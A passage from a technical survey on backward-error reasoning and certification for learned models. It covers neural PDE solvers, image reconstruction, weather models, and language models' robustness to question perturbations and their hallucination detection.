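The organisers still allow an error of up to 0.0001 in the *output*, because the program that checks counterexamples makes rounding errors too. A tool could submit the point (1, 0.35002), which lies inside the region and has a score of 0.00004, and get full points for claiming that the property fails. A tool that proved the property would also get full points, since a counterexample that is accepted only because of the tolerance doesn't invalidate a proof. Ladner and colleagues fixed the software versions used for checking, so these borderline decisions are reproducible, but they can still differ from the results of exact arithmetic.

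If an engineer chose the region to represent a sensor's accuracy, and isn't sure of that accuracy to within 0.0001, it is better to include the tolerance by enlarging the region before anyone runs a verifier. Proofs and counterexamples then refer to the same set of inputs.

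## Does a small residual validate a learned solver's answer?

The backward error test suits differential equations better than photographs because the equation defines the right answer. Anyone can substitute a proposed solution into the equation and compute the residual without knowing the true solution.

Physics-informed neural networks already use this residual in training. Such a network takes a time or position as input and returns the solution's value there. Training makes the residual small at chosen inputs, called collocation points, and penalises a wrong starting value.

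### The equation that the network solves exactly

Hillebrecht and Unger (2022), in *Certified machine learning*, consider equations of the form

u′(t) = F(t, u(t)), with u(0) = u₀.

A trained network returns an approximate solution û(t) of the equation u′ = F(t, u), with residual r(t) = û′(t) − F(t, û(t)). Like the numerical paths in Fillion's slides, û exactly solves the equation obtained by adding r(t) to the right-hand side, with starting value û(0). If only an added term and the starting value may change, this is the only change that makes û exact, so there is no need to search for the smallest one.

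The starting value needs its own check. For u′ = −2u with u(0) = 2, a network that always returns 0 has zero residual but starts at the wrong value.

To see how much error a residual can cause, take

u′ = λ(u − 1), with u(0) = 1.

The solution is 1 at all times, whatever λ is. Suppose a network starts correctly at 1 but has a constant residual of 0.001. Its error E = û − 1 then satisfies E′ = λE + 0.001, which gives

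E(t) = 0.001 × [exp(λt) − 1] / λ.

By time 2 the error is about 0.0002 if λ = −5 and about 4.4 if λ = 5. The errors differ because solutions move towards 1 when λ = −5 and away from it when λ = 5.

The backward error is 0.001 in both cases, so the factor of 22,000 between the two errors comes entirely from the conditioning. If the real system is subject to unknown influences of about 0.001, both answers are consistent with what the user knows, but for λ = 5 that isn't enough to predict u(2) by any method.

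### From a residual to an error bound

Hillebrecht and Unger's main theorem limits the error for any F with a Lipschitz constant L:

|u(t) − û(t)| ≤ exp(Lt) |u₀ − û(0)| + ∫₀ᵗ exp(L(t − s)) |r(s)| ds.

The first term is the effect of a wrong starting value, and the second is the accumulated effect of the residual. In the example, L is 5 for both signs of λ because the Lipschitz constant depends only on the magnitude of λ. The bound at time 2 is therefore 4.4 in both cases, which equals the actual error for λ = 5 but is 22,000 times too large for λ = −5.

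For linear systems, a second theorem replaces L with a number α that can be negative. Hillebrecht and Unger tested it on u′ = −2u, using a network with two hidden layers of four units each. With α = −2, the bound stayed slightly above the true error. They also tested the general theorem on a pendulum balanced on a moving cart. The bound held there too, but most of it came from the mismatch in the starting values.

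Their formula for α needs a correction. They set α to the largest real part of the system's eigenvalues and claim that no further constant is needed if the matrix is diagonalisable. The matrix with rows (−1, 100) and (0, −2) is diagonalisable and has eigenvalues −1 and −2, so by their claim every error should shrink. But an error of (0, 1) grows until its first component reaches 25, and then decays.

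*Reliable Error Estimation for PINNs* (Huseynov, Ahmadova and Bashirov, 2026) uses a safer number, μ, which bounds how fast the distance between two solutions can grow at any moment. It is negative if solutions always approach each other. In the example, μ equals λ. Rotation makes L large but doesn't affect μ, because rotating two points together doesn't change the distance between them.

| Test system | Proven lower bound | True error | Upper bound from μ | Upper bound from L |
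|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth with rotation | 0.033 | 0.039 | 0.060 | 23 |
| 96 components decaying at different rates | 7.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ | too large to plot |
| Growing oscillation | – | 0.00057 | 0.023 | 57,000,000 |

The lower bounds are useful because they can prove an answer is bad, whereas a large upper bound may only mean the analysis was crude.

All these bounds depend on constants that have to be established first. Huseynov and colleagues' constants hold only in a region that contains both the true and the computed solution. Hillebrecht and Unger estimate L from its values at the collocation points and warn that too few points can make the estimate too low and the bound invalid.

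### Bounds against measured errors

In equations that involve space, a stability constant replaces the exponential in the error bound. For example, a string fixed at x = 0 and x = 1 under a load a(x) has a shape u(x) that satisfies −u″ = a. The error of a proposed shape satisfies the same equation, with the residual as the load. A load of ε everywhere bends the string into the curve εx(1 − x)/2, which is ε/8 high in the middle, and no load of size ε or less bends it further. The error is therefore at most one eighth of the largest residual, plus any mismatch at the ends.

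The table compares such bounds with the errors the researchers measured against an exact or numerical solution. The Allen–Cahn and Burgers errors are averages over the region, and the others are the largest error at any point. Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers*, trained a separate network for each problem. Hsiang, George and Anandkumar (2026), in *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators*, used neural operators, which take a whole function, such as the load on the string, and return the solution for it, so one trained operator can handle many loads.

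| Equation | Source | Certified residual | Error bound | Measured error | Bound ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, two dimensions | Mukherjee and colleagues | 0.032 | 0.0040 | 0.0018 | 2 |
| Allen–Cahn (separating phases) | Mukherjee and colleagues | 0.00066 | 0.041 | 0.022 | 2 |
| Poisson, one dimension (the string) | Hsiang and colleagues | 0.11 | 0.016 | 0.0031 | 5 |
| Poisson, two dimensions | Hsiang and colleagues | 2.9 | 0.37 | 0.0049 | 76 |
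| Burgers (viscous flow) | Hsiang and colleagues | 0.27 | 1.0 | 0.0024 | 430 |
| Helmholtz (waves of one frequency) | Hsiang and colleagues | 0.28 | 18 | 0.00070 | 26,000 |

An engineer could use the bounds in the first two rows, but not the one in the last row. Hsiang and colleagues chose the Helmholtz equation as a stress test because it resonates, meaning a disturbance near the natural frequency grows enormously. The stability constant has to allow for a residual at that frequency. The network's error was tiny, so its residual evidently had little content there.

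A residual can also be large when the answer is good. Suppose a network returns the string's correct shape plus a ripple of height 0.001 with ten full waves. The residual contains the ripple's second derivative, which reaches 0.001 × (20π)², or about 3.9. The error bound is then 0.49, nearly 500 times the true error. This answer would fail a tolerance on the residual, although it is accurate to 0.001 everywhere. Rejecting it would be right only if the user needs the string's curvature and not just its position.

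Replacing the worst-case constant with a calculation for the particular answer can give a sharper error estimate. *Learning inadequacy of Bayesian neural operators for PDE-constrained inference and design* (2026) does this with one step of Newton's method, starting from the operator's prediction. The same step works for the square root of 2, where the answer 1.4 leaves a residual of 1.4² − 2 = −0.04 and the slope of x² at 1.4 is 2.8. Dividing the residual's size by the slope gives an estimated error of 0.0143, and the true error is 0.0142. For a differential equation, the step requires solving a linear problem, and the accompanying theorem applies only if the prediction is close enough to the solution.

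For chaotic systems, Hsiang and colleagues report no useful error bounds, because the worst-case constant grows exponentially with time. The residual can still reveal a failure. They trained an operator on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard model of chaos, and repeatedly fed its output back in as input, advancing 0.1 time units per step. The certified residual stayed below 10 for eight steps, then jumped to about 100,000 around steps 9 to 11. The output's height was still moderate then, so a user who checked only the height might have missed the problem.

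### Between the sampled points

A residual that is zero at every sampled point doesn't guarantee that it is small elsewhere. In the example with λ = 5, suppose the network's residual is

r(t) = 0.0005 × [1 − cos(200πt)].

The residual is zero at t = 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on, so the solution looks perfect when checked at all 201 such points up to time 2. Between the points the residual rises to 0.001, and its average is 0.0005. The solution's error at time 2 is about 2.2.

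Mukherjee and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the equation is u = 0. Their functions are zero at every sampled point and 1 almost everywhere else. Adding points doesn't help, because steeper functions can do the same. Training makes this kind of mistake somewhat more likely, because it reduces the residual only at the collocation points. A check should therefore at least use different points.

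Proving that the residual is small everywhere requires a limit on how fast it can change. In the first example, its slope is never more than about 0.314, and no time is more than 0.005 from a sampled point. The residual is therefore at most 0.0016 everywhere, which is close to its true maximum of 0.001. Mukherjee and colleagues prove a general result of this kind: if the candidate solutions cannot become arbitrarily steep, driving the residual to zero at more and more points leads to the true solution. For their certified figures, they used bound propagation and similar methods to cover the whole region. Bounding the residual for their two-dimensional Poisson problem took 45 minutes.

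Neural operators have the same problem on the input side, because programs store an input function as values on a grid. Hsiang and colleagues take the function sin(2πx), stored at eight points, and add the ripple 0.1 × [1 − cos(16πx)]. The ripple is zero at all eight points, so the stored values stay the same, but the function's average rises by 0.1. Their example operator passes the average on to its output, so the correct output also rises by 0.1 everywhere. A verifier that uses only the grid values cannot detect this change.

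Their own method bounds slopes as well as values, so its guarantees cover the gaps. It requires an input that is defined everywhere, so if the input consists of measurements, somebody has to choose a curve through them, and the certificate applies only to that curve. The method also does not account for floating-point errors.

### Pictures that fit the measurements

A differential equation with a given starting value usually has one solution. But many different images can often fit the same medical scan, because scanners save time or radiation by collecting fewer measurements than the image has pixels. Suppose an image has two pixels and the scanner measures only their sum, which is 2. The images (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2) all fit this measurement exactly. If the true image is (1, 1) and a program returns (2, 0), the residual is zero even though one pixel is twice as bright as it should be.

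The scanner turns an image x into measurements y = Ax. The changes to x that leave y the same form the kernel of A, and a residual contains no information about them. Each list of measurements therefore corresponds to a set of images rather than a single one, so there is no reference function from measurements to images.

Every reconstruction method therefore relies on an assumption about what images look like. Sparse regularisation, an established approach, assumes that a few simple components can describe the image. Neural networks learn their assumption from training images.

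*On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (Antun, Renna and colleagues, 2019) tested six networks for magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and computed tomography (CT). In the first test, an algorithm searched for a tiny change to the image that would greatly alter the reconstruction. In the second, the researchers added small visible details, such as card symbols or the words "CAN U SEE IT". In the third, they gave the networks more or fewer measurements than in training.

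| Network | Tiny changes | Small added details | More measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep MRI | severe false features | preserved | better image |
| AUTOMAP | image badly distorted | preserved | cannot use them |
| MRI-VN | severe false features | partly lost | no improvement |
| Med 50 (CT) | clear false features | – | worse image |
| Ell 50 (CT) | – | all lost | worse image |
| DAGAN (MRI) | – | badly blurred | worse image |

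Some of the false features would be hard for a doctor to dismiss. The smallest change to Deep MRI's input was invisible, but it produced a plausible scan that was wrong. Sparse regularisation gave stable results in the same tests, so bad conditioning alone doesn't explain the failures. Antun and colleagues deliberately looked for the worst case, and they accept that large statistical studies might show such failures to be infrequent.

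A residual check would catch some of these errors. Ell 50, whose training images contained only ellipses, erased the added letters completely. If r is the missing detail, the reconstruction's simulated measurements differ from the real ones by Ar. A program could detect this difference unless r lies in or near the kernel of A. It would also miss false features in or near the kernel.

Forcing every reconstruction to fit the data would not solve the problem either. Suppose the scanner makes a second, very weak measurement, 0.001 times the difference between the two pixels. The image (1, 1) now gives the measurements (2, 0), and the image (2, 0) gives (2, 0.002). A method that gets both images right has to change its output by 1.41 when the measurements change by 0.002, so it amplifies noise about 700 times. A method that gets (2, 0) right but changes its output slowly will return almost the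 same image for (1, 1), so one patient's bright pixel will appear in another patient's image.

Gottschling, Antun and colleagues prove general results of this kind in *The troublesome kernel* (2020). A method that performs too well on one image can wrongly transfer details from that image to another, and a method that performs too well on two or more can produce false details or become unstable. They also show that such failures, where they occur, are not rare events, and that standard training may encourage them. This is plausible because training rewards a network for reproducing every detail in the training images, including details the measurements cannot determine.

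A doctor who sees a suspicious spot would find it more useful to search for a second image that fits the measurements equally well but has no spot. If there is a realistic one, the scan hasn't established that the spot exists. This applies Fletcher's rule that a conclusion should hold for all sufficiently similar models.

### Starting states that reproduce the weather

Residual checks also need an equation that the right answer satisfies. Hsiang and colleagues point out that this excludes weather models trained purely on data. For one such model, with 572.5 million parameters, they could certify only a property of its output, namely that its six-hour forecast for one July afternoon in 2023 is at most 47.24 °C anywhere in California. This bounds the forecast but not the actual temperature.

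Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim use a different comparison in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025). They run GraphCast, a machine-learned weather model, from a recorded past state of the atmosphere and measure how far its forecast is from the weather that followed. They then use backpropagation, which is normally used to adjust a network's weights, to work out how to change the starting state so that the difference shrinks. After many small changes, the forecast follows the observed weather much more closely.

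This reverses the roles in the backward error test. Let x be the recorded starting state, h the weather model and f the real atmosphere:

- Backward error looks for a nearby x′ with f(x′) = h(x), so that the model's forecast is what the atmosphere would have done from x′.
- Vonich and Hakim look for a nearby x′ with h(x′) ≈ f(x), so that the model's forecast from x′ is what the atmosphere did from x.

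The second search can show whether small errors in the starting state could account for a bad past forecast. It needs the observed outcome, so it can't help anyone decide whether to accept tomorrow's forecast. When GraphCast was rerun from optimised starting states, its forecasts remained skilful for at least 33 days, more than twice the conventional limit of about two weeks.

Adjusting the starting state can also hide a fault in the model. Suppose the true law is u′ = 5(u − 1), starting at 1, and a faulty model has an extra term of 0.001. The observed value at time 2 is 1, but the model predicts 5.4. Lowering its starting value by 0.0002 makes it predict 1. But the recorded start was correct, and the change only cancels the model's error. With the lowered starting value, the true law gives −3.4 at time 2.

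Vonich and Hakim ran this kind of check by giving the starting states optimised for GraphCast to a different model, Pangu-Weather. Its forecasts improved significantly, but less than GraphCast's. They conclude that the optimisation partly corrected real errors in the recorded states and partly compensated for GraphCast's biases.

*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) offers another explanation for the long forecasts. It argues that the two-week limit applies to predicting the complete state of the atmosphere, and that the optimised states favour large, slowly changing patterns that remain predictable for longer. If that were the whole explanation, the same states should have helped Pangu-Weather about as much as GraphCast.

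## Can the test be applied to a language model's answers?

A language model takes a question in words and returns an answer in words. Let q be the question that the user asked and h(q) the model's answer, and let the reference function say which answers are correct for each question. The backward error of the answer is the distance from q to the nearest question that it answers correctly:

min { d(q, q′) : h(q) is a correct answer to q′ }.

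Suppose a user asks "What is the capital of Australia?" and the model answers "Sydney". That answer is correct for "What is the largest city of Australia?" If d counts the word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one question into the other, the two questions are 2 apart, so the backward error is at most 2.

In the numerical cases, a small backward error made an answer acceptable only if the input was uncertain. Most questions don't have this uncertainty. A user who asks for the capital of Australia wants the capital, so "Sydney" is wrong even though it is exact for a question about the largest city. But sometimes the wording is ambiguous. "What is the capital of Georgia?" could refer to the country or the American state, so "Atlanta" is exact for a question that the user may well have meant. Misspellings and speech recognition errors create the same kind of uncertainty.

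Counting changed words is a poor way to measure the distance between two questions. If a user asks for the capital of Canada and the model answers "Canberra", replacing "Canada" with "Australia" makes the answer correct. A test that allows one changed word would accept "Canberra", along with the capital of every other country that has a one-word name.

### Rebuilding the question from the answer

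Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues (2024), in *InterrogateLLM*, used a related idea to detect hallucinations, which are false answers that sound plausible. Their method works backwards from the answer:

1. A prompt gives a language model a few example questions with their answers, followed by a new question. The model answers it.
2. A second prompt reverses the examples, so that each answer comes before its question, and ends with the model's new answer. The same model or a different one supplies a question to match.
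3. The program repeats step 2 five times, raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, from 0.6 to 0.92.
4. An embedding model turns the original question and each reconstructed question into a vector. The program computes the cosine similarity of each pair, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction.
5. If the average similarity is below 0.91, the program flags the answer as a hallucination.

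Yehuda and colleagues chose the threshold using a separate collection of similar and dissimilar sentence pairs. They then tested the method on the casts of 3,000 films, the authors and publication years of 3,000 books, and the capitals of 181 countries. The table gives results for reconstructions by three models together. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of false answers that the program flags and the share of correct answers that it passes, so random guessing scores 50%. They compared their method with SelfCheckGPT, which asks the same question several times and checks whether the answers agree.

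| Model and task | Hallucinations | Balanced accuracy, InterrogateLLM | Balanced accuracy, SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, films | 37% | 69.9% | 68.4% |
| GPT-3, books | 38% | 65.6% | 62.9% |
| Llama-2 7B, films | 87% | 81.3% | 63.4% |
| Llama-2 7B, books | 66% | 76.1% | 71.0% |
| Llama-2 7B, capitals | 25% | 94.8% | 92.7% |
| Llama-2 13B, films | 72% | 77.3% | 68.9% |
| Llama-2 13B, books | 58% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
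| Llama-2 13B, capitals | 60% | 96.4% | 89.1% |

GPT-3 made no mistakes on the capitals. SelfCheckGPT often missed a hallucination because the model made the same mistake each time it answered the question. Working backwards from the answer is a different task, so the model is less likely to repeat the mistake.

The method doesn't measure a backward error, because there is no reference function to determine which questions the answer is correct for. Instead, a language model reconstructs the question from the answer, and its reconstruction can repeat the original mistake. If a model wrongly associates a set of actors with a film, it may name those actors when asked about the film and name the film when given the actors. Yehuda and colleagues observed this, and found that using several models for the reconstruction reduced the problem.

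Correct answers can also fail the test. "Agatha Christie, 1934" is correct for both *Murder on the Orient Express* and *Why Didn't They Ask Evans?*, so a model reconstructing the question from the answer may choose the wrong title. The backward error is zero because the answer fits the original question. But the program averages over all the reconstructions, while backward error uses only the closest question. Yehuda and colleagues also tried using the highest of the five similarities, which is closer to the definition of backward error, but the average worked better in most cases.

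Partly false answers are another difficulty. For the films, the researchers divided the number of names shared by the real and generated casts by the number of different names across both, and counted any score below 80% as a hallucination. If a model lists all ten actors in a film and invents three more, the score is 10/13, or 77%. The answer counts as a hallucination, even though the ten real names would probably be enough to identify the film.

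### Round trips for programs and proofs

For computer code, a round trip can end with a check that doesn't depend on wording. Suppose one model writes a program, a second describes what it does, and a third writes a new program from the description. Running both programs on the same inputs shows whether they behave alike on those inputs. Both programs could still be wrong, for example if the first model misread the user's request and the description repeated the misreading.

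A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a formal proof, so the proof is exact for the formal statement. The remaining doubt is whether that statement means the same as the question in English. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so the rule a − b + b = a is false for natural numbers but true for integers. Someone who chooses the wrong type formalises a nearby claim with a different truth value. Translating the formal statement back into English may reveal the mistake, but only if the translator mentions the type.

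### Small edits that change the answer

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether models change their method when a small edit to a problem requires it. They started with 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of American school competition problems. Twelve doctoral students wrote two variants of each, changing as little of the text as possible. The original method still works for the simple variant, which often just has different numbers, but not for the hard one. The correct answer changes in both.

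The table shows results for five of the 18 models, all without external tools.

| Model | Original | Simple variant | Hard variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

The hard variants are harder mathematics, so the drop doesn't prove that the models confused them with the originals. Individual errors are better evidence. One hard variant asks for the *smallest* integer n that satisfies

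⌊n²/9⌋ − ⌊n/3⌋² = 2,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The correct answer is 10. In 5 of 20 attempts, o1-mini answered "10 and 13", which are all the integers that satisfy the equation. The original problem had a 4 and a 2 in place of the 9 and the 3, and it asked for all integer values. So the model's answer is exactly right for a question that differs from the one asked by three words.

In another problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give presentations. The original task is to find the probability that the three sit next to one another. Of the 120 possible groups, 10 sit together, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard variant, the presenters are ordered, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must therefore sit in the middle, which lowers the probability to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed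 in half of 20 attempts, and in 30% of those failures it reduced the problem to the original one and answered 1/12.

Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors each from o1-mini and Claude, choosing problems for which the model had solved the original or the simple variant. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's to assumptions or methods carried over from the original. But for most of the 18 models, fewer than 10% of the errors on hard variants matched the original problem's answer. A model that applies the old method to the new numbers can produce an answer that is wrong for both problems, so the answer's backward error may be larger than the edit.

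When given the original problem and its solution as an example, large commercial models solved 24% to 40% of the hard variants they had previously got wrong, but failed on many they had previously solved. The net gain was less than 5% for most models.

Embeddings don't provide a safe tolerance either. Huang and colleagues used them to search for each variant's original among all 279 problems. On a scale where 1 means the original always comes first, the simple variants scored 0.995 and the hard ones 0.986. The search finds the original almost as reliably for a hard variant as for a simple one, even though the hard variant needs a different solution.

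Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, made an even smaller edit, changing one number in school maths problems that a model could solve without writing out its reasoning. They then checked whether any of ten attempts still gave the old answer. In English, the old answer appeared for 27% to 32% of the problems when the three models answered directly, and for 16% to 25% when they reasoned first. These figures are upper limits on memorisation, because about a tenth of the edits left the correct answer unchanged.

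An edit can also make a question unanswerable. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) reports a test of four models that included questions with impossible premises. Such a question might ask how much someone earns in five days by working 30 hours a day at $10 an hour. The answer "$1,500" would be right if the question said "weeks" and "week" instead of "days" and "day", but the right response to the question as written is to point out that a day has only 24 hours. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the models scored 0.07 or 0.08 for recognising such problems. They usually did the arithmetic and returned a number. The smallest model, phi4-mini, scored 0.47. Another language model assigned these scores, and Golsefid did not compare them with human judgements.

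### Edits that should change nothing

Other edits change the wording but not the correct answer. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, made 677 pairs of school maths problems. In 341 pairs they replaced the characters' names, and in 336 they changed the format of the numbers, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". The table gives the share of pairs in which a model solved the original but not the altered version.

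| Model | Different names | Different number format | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 45.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 28.8% |

These figures include only changes from right to wrong, so they are not the same as drops in accuracy. All three models are small and date from 2023 or 2024.

Golsefid's results suggest that better models are much less sensitive. An automatic process generated 4,473 altered versions of 100 school maths problems. One language model checked whether the altered text still implied the original, and another judged whether the meaning had changed, but some types of edit did not go through both checks. The table shows how often the models answered correctly. Larger edits are given more weight in every row except the first.

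| Edit | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Paraphrase | 96.5% | 91.7% | 86.7% | 68.5% |
| Misspellings and other noise | 98.9% | 93.5% | 85.3% | 47.2% |
| Formatting | 98.5% | 94.6% | 81.2% | 73.2% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6% | 94.7% | 68.3% | 72.9% |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1% | 74.0% | 69.2% | 56.1% |

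Paraphrasing, noise and formatting barely affected the two strongest models, which are from 2025 and have since been surpassed by newer ones. Even phi4-mini, which is smaller than the models Han and colleagues tested, lost only four points from paraphrasing and none from formatting. Scoring may explain part of the difference between the studies' results. Han and colleagues told the models to put the final answer after a fixed marker, while Golsefid's program accepted several formats and otherwise took the last number in the response. A stricter program could count a correct answer in the wrong format as a mistake.

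Reasoning also helps. Liu and colleagues paraphrased problems that their models had solved without reasoning. Given ten attempts per problem, the models solved 70% to 86% of the English versions when they answered directly and 99% or more when they reasoned first.

A deliberate search can still find harmful paraphrases that random sampling misses. Liang describes a method called SECA that tries natural rewordings of a question until one makes the model fail. It often succeeded on both open and commercial models, and making the question slightly longer or more detailed was often sufficient. A high average score on paraphrases therefore doesn't prove that the model will answer every paraphrase correctly.

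These studies, together with the problems whose answers do change, show why distance in wording is a poor tolerance. Replacing one number barely alters the wording but changes the answer, while a thorough paraphrase can replace most of the words without changing the answer. Pixel distance is a similarly poor measure of how different two images look to people.

Suppose instead that we had a perfect measure of meaning and allowed only questions that mean the same as the original. These questions would all have the same correct answers, so the backward error test would accept exactly the answers an ordinary marker would, as it does for an image far from any boundary between labels. The test adds something only when the question is ambiguous and the allowed versions have different answers, as with the capital of Georgia.

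### Certificates that count changed words

A certificate for text can guarantee that a model's output stays the same if someone replaces at most d words of the input. Randomized smoothing can provide one by hiding words at random instead of adding Gaussian noise.

Suppose a review has ten words and each sample shows the model three of them, chosen at random. If an attacker replaces one word, the share of samples that don't show it is

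C(9, 3) / C(10, 3) = 84/120 = 70%,

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. The attacker can therefore affect at most 30% of the samples. If the model labels more than 80% of them "positive", more than half will still be positive after the change, and the majority label stays the same. In general, replacing d of n words affects a share

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

of the samples. Two changed words would affect 53% of the samples in this example, so no certificate is possible at that radius.

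*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of this method to GPT-3.5. A language model first ranks the words in the text by importance, and the program keeps only the top-ranked ones. It then makes 1,000 altered copies by replacing random words with synonyms from WordNet, a large dictionary database, or with words that have similar embeddings. Another program compares the meaning of each copy with the original and discards copies that differ too much. A clustering algorithm groups the remaining copies, and only the largest group is used in the vote.

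The table gives the average certified radius for 2,000 examples from each dataset. RanMASK leaves the hidden words blank, and SelfDenoise has a language model fill them in.

| Method | Sentiment of a sentence (SST-2) | News topic (AG News) | Maths problem (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 words | 2.78 words | 0.80 words |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 words | 3.08 words | 0.92 words |
| CluCERT | 1.58 words | 3.51 words | 1.16 words |

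All these radii apply to the shortened text. Changing a word in the full text could also change which words are kept, and the radii don't account for that.

CluCERT's proof has a more serious gap. It assumes that if a sample hides every changed word, the original and the attacked text produce the same sample. That would be true if the program left hidden words blank, but it replaces them with their synonyms, so "thoughtful" might become "considerate" where "rude" would become "impolite". The attacker's change can therefore affect samples that the proof treats as safe. The filtering creates a similar problem, because the formula for Δ describes all the samples, but the votes come only from those that remain.

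Wang and colleagues also multiply Δ by a factor γ, which they set to approximately p, the share of samples with the winning label. This assumes that the model's label is independent of whether the changed words are visible, but an attacker would choose words whose visibility affects the label. Suppose the ten-word review contains "thoughtful", and the model answers "positive" whenever that word is visible and in 64% of the other samples. Then p is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.64, or 74.8%. The approximate formula gives 0.748 − 0.748 × 0.3 = 52.4%, which is enough for a one-word certificate. But if the attacker replaces "thoughtful" with "rude", only 0.7 × 0.64, or 44.8%, of the samples are sure to stay positive. The majority could change, so the certificate would be false. The radii in CluCERT's row are therefore better read as estimates than as proven limits.

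Even a valid certificate of this kind could guarantee the wrong behaviour. Wang and colleagues consider attacks that use synonyms, but their definition of the radius allows any replacement. A one-word certificate for "a good film" therefore requires the model to give "a bad film" the same label. For a maths problem, it requires the model to give the same answer after a number is changed, which is the mistake that Liu and colleagues tested for. A useful certificate would cover only replacements that leave the correct answer unchanged, and somebody would have to decide which replacements do.

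The radius also leaves out insertions and deletions. Wang and colleagues cite work on certificates that hold within a limited Levenshtein distance, which counts both. Such a certificate would cover a missing letter or an extra word, but it would also cover the insertion of "not", which can reverse a sentence's meaning.

### Certificates for random edits

In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) certify answers against random edits instead of the worst possible edit. Their edits change the layout of prompts or add typing errors, markup, and Unicode characters that are invisible or look like ordinary letters. The certificate includes no check that these edits preserve meaning, so that depends on how the edits were designed.

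Zhou and colleagues tested versions of Llama, Olmo and Qwen with seven or eight billion parameters on classification tasks in which the first word or word fragment of the output determines the label. Changes in layout lowered balanced accuracy by an average of 17% to 26% of its original value, depending on the model. However, they had selected tasks on which edits reduced performance, so these averages are weak evidence about ordinary tasks.

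The certificate uses the margin, which is the gap between the score of the correct label and the highest score of any other. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 10% of the margins after random edits lie more than √10, or about 3.16, standard deviations from their average. The certificate therefore requires the average to be at least 3.16 standard deviations above zero. Suppose the margin is 3, and edits lower it by 1 on average with a standard deviation of 0.8. The average margin after an edit is 2, which is less than the required 3.16 × 0.8 = 2.53, so the certificate fails.

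Zhou and colleagues address this by estimating the average shift and subtracting it from the model's scores, a step they call debiasing. If debiasing restores the average margin to 3 without increasing the spread, the certificate succeeds, and at least 90% of random edits leave the answer correct. The table shows the average share of examples with such a certificate.

| Model | Layout: before | Layout: after debiasing | Text edits: before | Text edits: after debiasing |
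|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 7.9% | 17.4% | 20.7% | 29.5% |
| Olmo 7B | 8.9% | 36.4% | 8.8% | 13.5% |
| Qwen 8B | 9.4% | 55.7% | 32.4% | 63.8% |

Debiasing usually made the models somewhat less accurate on unedited prompts. For text edits, Llama's balanced accuracy on those prompts fell by an average of 16%.

This certificate covers correctness, unlike a smoothing certificate, because its margin refers to the correct label. It therefore requires knowing that label, at least in tasks with more than two classes. Zhou and colleagues extend the guarantee to new examples by assuming they come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, but the resulting guarantees are much weaker. For Qwen with layout changes, the guaranteed share of correct answers on edited prompts was 2% before debiasing and 38% after.

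The certificate does not give a radius measured in words. Zhou and colleagues use "robustness radius" for how far an edit can move the model's internal scores, so in their work a smaller radius is better. The guarantee also depends on the type of edit. It allows 10% of edits to fail, and an attacker who searches for a harmful prompt, as SECA does, can choose one of those.

### From labels to longer answers

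Smoothing counts votes, so different samples must be able to produce the same output. This is easy when the output is one of two sentiment labels or four news topics. Wang and colleagues made it possible for maths problems by telling the model to return only the final number. If they had also certified the explanation, almost every sample would have been worded differently and no version would have won a majority. Grouping explanations by meaning would help, but the certificate would then depend on the program that does the grouping.

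Zhou and colleagues also tried debiasing on tasks with longer outputs, this time by correcting values inside the network. On GSM8K, text edits lowered Qwen's score by 34 percentage points. Correcting an early layer recovered about two-thirds of this loss, while correcting a late layer made the results worse. They describe these tests, which measure accuracy and don't provide certificates, as preliminary.

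A long answer may also have no backward error. Suppose a user asks for a description of Australia's capital, and the model writes that the city contains the national parliament and a famous opera house on a harbour. The parliament is in Canberra and the opera house is in Sydney, so no change of city makes the whole description right, just as no change to two lists reproduces a rounded multiplication table. A checker could split the description into claims, such as "Canberra has a famous opera house on its harbour", but each claim is true or false whatever the user asked, so checking it doesn't require searching for a nearby question.

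## What do perturbation guarantees leave unproved?

Even with a sound verifier and a sensible input metric, a certificate covers only the perturbation set around each checked input. Statistical methods can extend the result to future inputs, but only on average and only if those inputs come from the same distribution. Several theorems also bound how robust an imperfect model can be, or how much data it takes to learn a robust one.

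### From a certified sample to future inputs

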